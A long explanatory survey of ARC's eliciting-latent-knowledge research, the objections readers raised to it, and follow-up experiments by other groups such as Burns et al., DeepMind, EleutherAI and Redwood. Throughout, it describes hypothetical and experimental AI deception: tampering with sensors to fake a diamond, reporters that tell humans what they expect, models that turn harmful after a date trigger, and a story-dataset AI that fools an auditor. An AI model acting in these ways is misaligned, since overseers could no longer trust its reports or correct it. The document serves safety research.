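# How readers and other alignment groups responded to the Alignment Research Center's theory posts

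## What ARC proposed in its theory posts

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. It publishes much of its thinking in long, informal posts. Since 2021, readers have argued over these posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where alignment researchers discuss each other's work, and other organisations have taken up some of the same problems. Separately from its theory work, ARC once had a team that evaluated AI models, which is now an independent organisation called METR.

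ARC says it now aims to find formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour, which use a network's weights to explain why it produces the outputs it does. It came to this aim by asking how to get a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer, a narrower problem that ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem through an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond in a room filmed by a camera. The building has more sensors and actuators than a human could operate well, so an AI runs them. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor and picks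 one whose forecast looks good to human judges.

Some of those sequences may look good for the wrong reason. A thief could take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it goes on showing a diamond. The forecast footage would show nothing wrong, but to forecast it correctly, the predictor must somewhere have computed that the swap or the tampering would happen. It "knows" this in the sense that the fact affects its computation, even though the fact never appears in its output. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors did not want to rely on them, since the search might then find plans that fool the extra cameras too.

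ARC's baseline idea was to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Humans would train the reporter on easy cases, where they are confident of the truth, and hope that it would also answer honestly in hard ones.

Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the forecast footage would believe. Both give the same answers on the easy cases, so training does not favour the translator. If the human labellers make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it copies them. When the footage is faked well enough to fool a person, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is still there. A search that relies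 on the simulator would therefore again favour plans that fool people.

### One counterexample is enough

Christiano, Cotra and Xu argued only that training might produce the human simulator. That was enough for ARC to reject the method, because its worst-case standard rules out any proposal with a single plausible counterexample. Christiano had set out this approach in *My research methodology*, also from 2021. He was looking for training methods for which nobody could tell a plausible story ending in an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction.

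ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case partly because it fears that a method that works on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. The worst-case standard also speeds up research, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to characterise how it behaves in practice. ARC accepts that it may miss strategies that exploit some helpful feature of real models. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that meets the standard at 25 to 50 percent, and in the ELK report he put the chance of a worst-case solution to ELK at perhaps 50 percent.

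ARC does this work through a game called the builder-breaker method. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a case where it would yield a bad reporter. The builder can argue that the case is implausible, but must propose another strategy if that argument fails.

In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted human should operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, while the direct translator gets it right. The breaker replies with a simulator that checks all hundred weaknesses, reasoning as well as possible within human concepts, and so matches the operator's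 labels. The breaker wins the round because this simulator still fails once the AI uses an attack that no human has the concepts for, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts memory under innocent-looking conditions.

The builder can try to give the humans better concepts by having AI assistants do science for them. But ARC also requires a solution to be competitive, meaning that it uses only a little more computation than training the unaligned system would. The breaker can answer that ordinary training might pick up some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process that explains them to people. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalties on a reporter's complexity, on its computing time and on inconsistency between its answers. They found a possible failure for each, though they thought some of the failures were unconvincing and that progress on the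 problem was still possible. ARC's report drew a large response.

### Explanations short of proof

By late 2022 ARC had moved almost entirely to the approach that the ELK report had listed as its top candidate, which was to look at the reasons behind a pattern in the model's outputs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applied the idea to the diamond example. On a normal day the diamond appears on camera because a stable arrangement of atoms keeps reflecting light into the lens. After a theft the camera shows the same image because the thief built something that reflects light in the same way. Given an explanation of the normal case, one could check whether it still applies to any new forecast.

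ARC's proposal needed a notion of explanation other than proof or repeated testing. Nobody expects to prove, from the weights of a complex network, that the diamonds in its forecasts stay where they are. Running the network many times shows that they do, but not why. ARC wanted heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it and can be revised in light of further considerations. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) bases its account of such arguments on the rule that two quantities should be treated as unrelated until someone gives a reason to connect them.

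Their main example was twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two and are both prime. Near a number N, roughly one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million that is about 1 in 14 (more exactly, 13.8). How often are x and x + 2 both prime? With no information about a connection, multiply the two chances:

1/13.8 × 1/13.8 ≈ 1/191

So the presumption of independence predicts about one twin pair per 191 numbers. But whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. That raises the estimate to 1 in 95. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. Under independence, the chance that 3 divides neither number is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In fact 3 can never divide both, so it divides one of them 2/3 of the time and neither 1/3 of the time. Since 1/3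 is three quarters of 4/9, the estimate falls to 1 in 127. The same kind of correction for 5 lowers it to 1 in 136. After correcting for all the larger primes, the estimate is 1 in 145, which makes twin pairs about 32 percent more common than the first estimate.

Each of these figures was a sensible best guess given the connections noticed so far, and each was revised when somebody noticed another. That is what "revisable" means here, and it differs from an ordinary margin of error. If we use x and x + 1 instead of x and x + 2, the opening step is the same, and it again predicts 1 pair in 191 and, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounted for bad luck but not for the chance of having overlooked something.

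Christiano and colleagues wanted to turn this habit of mathematicians into a program called a heuristic estimator. It would take a claim and any number of arguments and always return a best guess based on them, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict without a valid proof. They listed six properties the estimator should have, such as not changing its estimate in response to an irrelevant argument, and they knew of no program with all six.

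ARC proposed practising this kind of estimate on logic circuits. In one circuit with three random input bits, treating every gate as independent gives a 30/64 chance that the output is 1. The true chance is 1/4, because two of the gates share an input. Pointing out the shared input corrects the estimate, as pointing out divisibility by 3 did for the primes. A neural network is also a computation made of simple steps, though a vastly larger one, and ARC hoped to correct estimates about it the same way.

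### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's approach assumes its no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short heuristic explanation. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of 10, one would expect a reason, even if nobody could prove it. The name and the original idea come from the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

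ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gave a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble 3n bits so that every output comes from exactly one input. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a hit, meaning that its output also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand hits would be expected. The chance of no hits is around e^(−1024), a decimal point followed by more than 440 zeros. ARC reasons that a circuit with no hits must have some special structure. It conjectures that a single efficient checking program accepts some short hint (one whose length grows only polynomially with the circuit) for every circuit with no hits, but accepts no hint for 99 percent of random circuits.

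A trained network is similarly surprising because it performs far better than one with random weights. ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, so it needs every such behaviour to have an explanation. ARC wrote that if the conjecture were false, it might lose faith in explaining networks and change direction.

### Two uses for an explanation

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging an output that a model produced for a different reason than usual, even if the input and output both look ordinary. ARC proposed starting with training footage in which tampering is absent or very rare, and choosing a small number ε larger than the fraction of footage with tampering. The next step is to explain why the diamond usually appears safe in that footage. In a messy model, this explanation will combine many separate mechanisms. To check a new plan, the system looks for a subset of those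 mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect in training but doesn't account for the new case. If such a subset exists, the new case may depend on one of the rare bad mechanisms, so the system treats the plan as suspect.

ARC intended to solve ELK through mechanistic anomaly detection. The search for a plan discards any under which the diamond might appear safe for an abnormal reason, without relying on a reporter's answers.

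ARC hoped that MAD would also catch a model that behaves well only while it has to. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC discussed a model that is trained until day 40, checks the date, and turns against humans from day 50. Any accurate explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds and the detector flags the model without needing to identify what it is about to do.

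Low probability estimation (LPE) means estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) formally defines the task as estimating the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where M is the model, x is an input drawn from a given distribution, and C is a test that returns 1 when the behaviour occurs. In a million samples, a behaviour with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and one with probability 10⁻²⁰ will almost certainly both appear zero times.

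The gap matters because failures that are rare at first may become common later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The usual alternative to sampling is to search for inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, but ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argued that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

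A heuristic argument could estimate the probability of a bad output without any observed failures. Suppose an explanation shows that the bad output requires forty internal conditions to hold at once, each true half the time and apparently unrelated to the others. Under the presumption of independence, the estimate is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If someone then shows that two of the conditions almost always agree, the estimate roughly doubles.

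LPE bears on ELK less directly than MAD does. ARC's 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, linked MAD to both ELK and "alignment robustness" (roughly, keeping a model from turning harmful on unusual inputs), and linked LPE to robustness. *ARC progress update* connects LPE to ELK. Training a model to avoid catastrophe requires a detector for catastrophic outputs and an efficient way to estimate how often it would fire, which LPE supplies. But a model smarter than the detector could still fool it, which is close to the vault problem. When ARC tested LPE on small language models, the method inspired by heuristic explanations beat plain sampling but did no better than searching for triggering inputs.

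By 2026 ARC had shifted its emphasis toward estimation, and David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, had come to doubt the programme. ARC's overview from that year, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to watch a model during training, record structure as it forms, and use the record to improve a mechanistic estimator. Such an estimator estimates a model's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that unseen cases resemble sampled ones. ARC would then train the model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. MAD is optional in this plan, and ARC has mostly put it on hold.

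Christiano returned as executive director the same year. In *Returning to ARC* he reduced the programme to two bets. He thinks the first, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it.

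## Objections to the 2021 ELK report and ARC's answers

Soon after publishing the ELK report, ARC opened a contest for training strategies that might solve the problem. In January and February 2022 it received 197 proposals, none of which solved ELK. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000.

### What the contest paid for

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for an entry that handled every counterexample ARC had already described, even if a new counterexample could defeat it. ARC reserved $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break. The largest prize it gave was $20,000.

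ARC also paid for some ideas it already knew, because it wanted to support people while they learned about the problem. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest was mostly meant to find researchers ARC might hire. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight people and adds that Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 if board members had been eligible. He spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest and was not excited about any of his proposals as progress on alignment.

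The known counterexamples required entrants to allow for a predictor whose concepts are arbitrarily hard to translate into human ones, and for a human simulator that takes far less computation to run than any direct translator. Entrants also had to allow for tampering that no later action would reveal, for instance because a convincing simulation had replaced the cameras and controls. ARC suspected that better training data could not handle all these cases, and that training would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

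Some prize entrants tried to exploit a difference between the two kinds of reporter. A direct translator has to fit the internals of one particular predictor, but a human simulator mainly needs the predicted video, so it should work with many predictors. Training could then penalise any reporter that does. ARC's *ELK prize results* answered with a human simulator that escapes the penalty by first testing whether its predictor works as expected, and behaving inconsistently if it doesn't. To prevent this, two proposals would have penalised any reporter that was easy to convert to work with other predictors. ARC replied that training might produce a human simulator so obfuscated that converting it would be as hard as learning one from scratch, and that this obfuscated simulator could still be simpler than a direct translator.

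Another entrant suggested training many reporters, giving them strange inputs, and looking for the ones whose answers differ from the rest. If honest reporters are rare, these outliers should be more likely to be honest. But a reply in the discussion of the results pointed out that a human simulator can go wrong on strange inputs in exponentially many ways, and each variant may be more likely to emerge than an honest reporter. Most of the outliers would then be other bad reporters.

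### Whether one counterexample should be enough

All these rejections rest on ARC's worst-case standard. ARC acknowledged in its contest rules that the situations it described might never come up in practice. Akash Wasil, who had entered the contest, questioned the standard in a January 2023 review of the ELK report. He would rather rank proposals by how much they reduce risk. Under ARC's rule, a method that fails only in one contrived case is rejected just like one that fails everywhere, though the first might prevent a good deal of harm.

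Wasil still found the report very useful, mostly because it showed the builder-breaker method in use, which made him think through why a given training strategy might produce a dishonest reporter.

Under the worst-case standard, ARC doesn't have to estimate how a method usually behaves. Wasil's ranking would need such estimates, because how much a method reduces risk depends on how often real models meet the conditions that break it. In 2021 there was little evidence about how often that happens.

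Readers of Christiano's 2021 post on methodology also attacked his intuition that a worst-case solution ought to exist. He had called an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode", one that should be avoidable however the empirical facts turn out. One commenter found this bizarre, since both the commenter and Christiano thought that strongly optimising for almost anything leads there by default. Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet a bet that a newly finished bridge will stay up would nearly always win. The first commenter answered that the comparison works only if somebody can sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody could yet do this for AI.

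Christiano preferred a comparison with insecure software. If he wrote a program that began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would conclude that he had made an avoidable mistake, even if most programmers make the same one. But he conceded that he would not expect every bridge to have a design that holds in the worst case. His case for the worst-case standard therefore depends on alignment being more like software than like bridges, and he supported that only with an intuition. The contest did little to settle the matter, because failing to find a method in two months, with many entrants new to the problem, is weak evidence that none exists.

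The standard also leaves open what counts as a plausible failure. One reader pointed out that ARC is demanding protection against everything logically and physically possible if almost any story counts, but only ordinary caution if a story has to be likely. Christiano saw no need for a firm line and said researchers could keep going until even the most plausible remaining story was obviously implausible. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked him how strong a story had to be before he went back to changing the algorithm, Christiano said he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, which leaves the burden of proof with the builder.

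Vaniver, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, was much more favourable, judging the report mainly by its effect on the field. Vaniver thought it was one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community, because it got many people to work on the same problem at once and connected toy demonstrations with philosophical questions. Vaniver's review also praised the report's appendix for crediting earlier work on the problem. Vaniver believed ELK was still unsolved, and valued the episode partly because it taught people how quickly or slowly they could make progress on such problems.

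### What "the same diamond" means

Other readers asked whether ARC had posed a definite question. Commenting on ARC's announcement of the report, the alignment researcher Ramana Kumar distinguished two difficulties. Observations can mislead people about a situation they would understand if they saw it properly, as when a fake diamond sits on the pedestal, or the situation can be so strange that people would not know how to describe or judge it even with full information.

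Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the ELK report, replied that ARC was setting the strange situations aside, but still allowed for thefts whose methods people could not understand, as long as they could understand the outcome. A robber might use technology that no AI could explain to people within the available computing budget, but people would still understand that the diamond was gone.

Mark Xu set a slightly different limit. He wanted correct answers about diamonds "no matter how alien the world gets", including in some of the strange situations, but he excluded questions that people could answer only after further deliberation about what they mean. If the world changed faster than people could understand it, he hoped that honest answers to simple questions would help keep their immediate surroundings understandable while they worked out the rest.

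Christiano agreed that Kumar's distinction was real, but he preferred to apply it to properties of the world instead of whole situations. A situation can be bizarre in most respects and still leave no doubt about whether the diamond is in the room.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, doubted that this was safe. He argued that whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people divide the world into concepts, and that treating it as a fact about the diamond alone risks problems in a search for cases where the human concept breaks down. He accepted a method limited to judgements that people are competent to make, but objected to assuming, until something goes wrong, that they are competent at every judgement of interest.

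Kumar raised a related objection. Xu had said that there was no ambiguity about whether a diamond was present, but also that a human might be unable to find out from any set of observations. To Kumar, that inability looked like the same ambiguity Xu had ruled out. Christiano answered that one can imagine a toy universe and specify exactly which of its features give rise to human beliefs about diamonds. In such a universe, it can be clear that those features are present even if nothing its inhabitants could do would reveal them. He admitted that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but he was comfortable without one because the existing methods already failed in clear cases. He would want firmer concepts if every counterexample relied on a borderline case.

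That is a good defence of ARC's rejections, since a method that gets a clear case wrong is bad wherever the border lies. But it would not be enough to show that a method works, because a search over plans could find exactly the borderline cases that Christiano's clear examples leave out, as Steiner worried.

The same discussion covered what it means for the predictor to "know" something. One commenter proposed comparing states in the AI's model with states in the human's model by the later observations each predicts. The method would treat states with matching predictions as the same and flag unfamiliar states with no close match. Christiano asked what would happen if the cameras and controls were connected to a box that simulated whatever the human expects. The AI's predictions from this state would match the human's predictions from a good state, so the method would treat the two as the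 same.

The commenter replied that in this case the AI's model no longer contains any record of a difference, so there is no hidden knowledge to elicit. The commenter also expected outside events to disturb the box eventually, so the predictions would not match exactly. Christiano thought the knowledge was still there, because the AI had caused the tampering and had to reason about it to predict that the box would take over. He would have accepted a method that flagged the earlier steps instead of the final state, but he doubted that the proposed measure would identify those steps correctly if people could not see what was wrong with them either.

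### A reporter trained on its own answers

Alex Flint and his co-authors responded to ARC's request for feedback by arguing that a solution may be impossible. They required a reporter that never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", but they allowed it to say "no" too often, since refusing a good plan is safer than approving a bad one. The reporter also had to go beyond its training data by correctly answering "yes" in at least one case that humans could not label themselves.

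Suppose that people can judge any plan for the vault that uses a single actuator, and that a reporter trained on these plans never wrongly answers "yes, the diamond is safe." Suppose it gives that answer for some plan that uses two actuators. The answer must be true, so one can add the plan to the training data as if a human had labelled it. One then trains a new predictor and a new reporter on the larger set. The new reporter must also settle at least one further case, which is added to the data as well. If a suitable predictor can always be found, this process continues until no cases are left, and a finite set of easy answers would produce a reporter that is right about everything.

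Flint and his co-authors found this result too good to be true, so they doubted that the original reporter could exist. They argued that people extend their concepts to new situations according to what they care about. For example, at a paragliding event Flint attended, the organisers classed pilots as licensed or unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could have fitted this pilot into their categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A reporter that extends human concepts indefinitely would have to make such choices the way people would want, even though its training data contained only factual questions and nothing about values. Stopping before the concepts no longer applied would not avoid the problem, they argued, because the reporter would need to know people's values to know when to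 stop.

They said their argument might be mistaken and did not claim a proof. They had found no contradiction, but had not shown that the process ever reaches its end point.

Several readers found gaps. One considered a reporter that judges whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, starting with essays of up to 100,000 characters. If each round only teaches it to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay, it can keep settling new cases forever without learning to judge a long essay that has no trailing blanks. Flint accepted the objection and suggested requiring each round to settle some percentage of the remaining cases.

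Errors are a more serious problem for the repeated training. A reader supposed that each new label has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong and that the process needs about half a million labels. If the errors are independent, the chance that every label is right is less than 1 in 10²²². Flint agreed that perfect accuracy was too much to ask. He proposed trusting only the answers on which several separately trained reporters agree, perhaps one using cameras and another using microphones. A reader objected that the reporters' errors could still coincide, since all the sensors record the same physical world.

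Others objected that retraining a model on its own answers cannot create information. Flint said this was his point, because he had described the loop to cast doubt on any reporter that would make it work. But he conceded that the original data might already contain enough information to settle every case, and that the loop would then only be a slow way to extract it.

The strongest reply to the argument is that a reporter may answer "ambiguous". It could answer the easy cases and some clear-cut hard ones and decline the rest, and the search could then be limited to plans for which the answer is a clear yes. The repeated training would end before it covered every case. Another reader noticed that the argument started with cases where the question has a definite answer and then moved to cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. Its conclusion seemed implausible only because it included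 the second kind, which ARC had never promised to answer.

Flint replied that a reporter cannot always recognise which cases to decline. A surgical robot might turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy but then starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. The same change would not harm a diamond. Rotating either is harmless, so the reporter must somehow learn that mirroring differs from rotation, and that the difference matters only for the dog. Declining every mirror-image case would be safe, but Flint warned that refusing all sophisticated plans would leave the system unable to compete with less cautious ones.

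So the argument does not rule out a reporter that works on clear cases and stops early. But nobody in the exchange had a method for choosing a stopping point early enough to be safe but late enough to be useful.

### Whether ELK is the hard part

Nate Soares, who led the alignment nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in July 2022 that many research plans, including work on ELK, avoid the hard part of alignment. He expected that an AI's abilities would at some point carry over to a wide range of new problems, but that the good behaviour it learned in training would not. If so, an honest reporter might not stay honest after that point.

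Christiano asked for a concrete story in which this happens, which his builder-breaker method requires of any objection. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that making the problem concrete may itself be the hard part. The method tests proposals only against failures that somebody can already describe, so if Wentworth is right, a proposal could pass because nobody has yet been able to describe what is wrong with it.

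Christiano defended his approach by analogy with cryptography, as he had in his 2021 post. Early in modern cryptography, researchers could test a scheme by telling a story about how an outsider might learn something about the secret. These stories only gradually became formal definitions, such as semantic security (roughly, that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents). Vague worries about AI might become precise in the same way. The history of cryptography shows that this is possible, but cryptographers had the advantage of starting with a fairly clear idea of what an attacker wants.

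A reader of the 2021 post had already asked Christiano why the analogy did not make him much more pessimistic, as it had made the reader. Practical systems with security proofs had turned out to have weaknesses. Christiano expected that theorists could usually have described the attacks on these systems in advance, and that the weaknesses remained because few people cared enough about security to deal with them. He suggested checking this by comparing a modern implementation of SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, with the theoretical model behind its security proof. He said he might become more pessimistic if someone took him through real cases where an analysis had failed in subtle and surprising ways.

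Christiano thought the work could continue after researchers ran out of failure stories. They could then ask why such stories seemed impossible and try to write an argument that none exists. He considered this a much more distant goal, and expected experiments to replace more and more of the theory along the way.

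## How other organisations used the ELK problem

Other groups began running experiments on ELK within about a year of ARC's report. Most dropped the worst-case standard and measured how often a method worked on questions whose answers they already knew.

### Finding truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues kept ARC's premise that a model may internally represent a truth that its output does not state. They also wanted to avoid human labels, because a model trained on them can learn the labellers' mistakes.

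Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". The researchers run both texts through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the two groups can no longer be distinguished by the final word alone. They then train a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the text is true.

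The probe never sees a correct answer. Its training relies on the fact that a statement and its negation should have probabilities that sum to one. A probe could meet this condition by always answering 0.5, so the method also penalises indecision. The penalty for each question is

[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

A probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that gives both 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, and one that gives 1 and 0 has none.

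Burns and colleagues tried this on ten datasets with six models, but left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. On average, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for any general bias toward one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent.

The researchers also tested the models with wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, and the results matter more for ELK than the four-point gain. Most of the models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. In that case, the probe recovered correct answers that the model had stopped giving.

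However, a human simulator could pass the same consistency test, because a person with coherent beliefs also gives a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), a Google DeepMind group that included Rohin Shah, showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem was much wider. They proved that any way of sorting questions into two groups gives a probe with no penalty. For example, the questions could be sorted by whether they have an even or odd number of letters. For an even question, the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0. For an odd question it does the reverse. The probe gets no penalty because the two probabilities always sum to one and it is never undecided, but it has learned nothing about truth.

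This proves that such probes exist, but training might still favour the one that tracks knowledge. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. In many runs, CCS instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

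In a more realistic test, each prompt gave the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert whom everyone copies. The probes learned what Alice thought of the film instead of what the review said. In another experiment, on sorting texts by topic, the prompts described Alice's views only in general terms. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion.

These experiments resemble the counterexamples proposed by ARC's breaker, and would be enough to reject the method under the worst-case standard. They are weaker evidence about how often the method fails on ordinary text, since the researchers wrote the prompts to make the distracting feature prominent. In one instruction-tuned model, the distracting effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

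Farquhar and colleagues hypothesised that later unsupervised methods would have the same difficulty, because a model can represent the beliefs of other people or characters as well as its own knowledge. This is close to ARC's original worry about the human simulator.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, went back to using labels, but only on easy questions. This is close to ARC's baseline of training a reporter on questions people can answer and hoping it stays honest on the rest. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, but make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. In addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, the models accept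 a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so they label 21 + 34 = 65 as true.

In their main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best probe therefore recovered about 75 percent of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89 percent.

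Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output instead. CCS recovered 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions. This removed the main advantage of a method without labels, which is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer.

These results are good evidence that a model can keep a usable representation of the right answer while giving a wrong one. They are much weaker evidence about whether a probe is a direct translator. The researchers knew the answer to every question, including the "hard" ones, so a probe that had learned to predict what a well-informed person would say would have scored just as well as a direct translator. The models had also been trained to give correct answers in Alice's contexts, whereas ARC's predictor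 might never have been trained to put its knowledge into human terms.

### Detecting Bob without examples of Bob

Mallen and colleagues also tried mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged any later question whose outputs lay unusually far from that pattern. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

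But every normal example contained the name Alice, so a detector could have succeeded just by detecting a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for characters who make Bob's mistakes. They trained detectors on a few names from the first group and tested them on names not used in training. With one standard detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse or no better on all but one dataset. The 0.95 may therefore have depended partly on the name labels.

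Johnston and colleagues then tried detectors that used many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. The best ones were nearly perfect on arithmetic for both models, but average scores on Llama's other tasks were close to chance.

Some of those scores were low because Llama never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on several datasets, which left nothing to detect. It did learn to do so on questions about city populations, where the detectors averaged 0.49, and review sentiment, where they averaged 0.53. But the population data was flawed because the correct answer was always "true" in Alice's easy examples and never "true" in her hard ones, so the detectors' clearest failure was on sentiment.

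All these detectors look for statistical outliers. ARC wanted to explain a model's normal behaviour and check whether the explanation still holds, but nobody yet had such explanations for models of this size. The mixed results therefore don't refute ARC's approach, which David Matolcsi later criticised on theoretical grounds. They suggest that ordinary outlier detection is a poor substitute where mistakes are serious, though Johnston and colleagues thought it might be good enough for low-stakes uses.

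### The vault as a computer program

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built a test much closer to ARC's original story. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault as a short Python program containing a list with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three checks then report the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its text description mentions a diamond.

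In one example, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two checks so that they always pass. The robber then removes the diamond, and all three checks still report that it is there.

Redwood trained a model to predict the checks, as ARC's predictor forecasts the camera footage. The task was to use this model to tell real successes from fake ones. Researchers had a trusted set of simpler programs, in which the checks always matched the truth, but no correct labels for the rest. Unlike the quirky models, this setup tests whether a probe learns to predict the checks instead of whether a success is real, much as a human simulator reports what the camera shows.

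One of Redwood's techniques relies on tampering that only partly succeeded. If two checks pass and one fails, something has probably interfered with them, so the researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases and used it to look for the same signs where all the checks pass. Another removes from the model's activations the information that most directly predicts whether all the checks will pass, then trains a probe on what is left, using the trusted programs.

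Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. Redwood also built three other datasets:

| Dataset | What can mislead the checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The AI plans to fool an auditor | Three techniques beat the baselines but stayed far from the ceiling |
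| Rules for editing a text | Other edits imitate the effect of the rule in question | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Short programs with test cases | A wrong program passes every test | No technique beat the baselines |

The last of these is the closest to a problem that developers already face, so the failure there is discouraging. But the models predicted the test results poorly, so there was little knowledge for any technique to find.

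The successes depend on conditions that ARC's breaker could remove. An AI that always tampered successfully would leave no inconsistent checks to learn from. Redwood's researchers also wrote the vault's tampering code by hand, using 76 templates for the harder actions, so people have the concepts to understand every trick in it.

### Secrets and harder test models

More recent work has often studied models that hide something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The researchers could recover it both with methods that used only the model's outputs and with methods that examined its internals.

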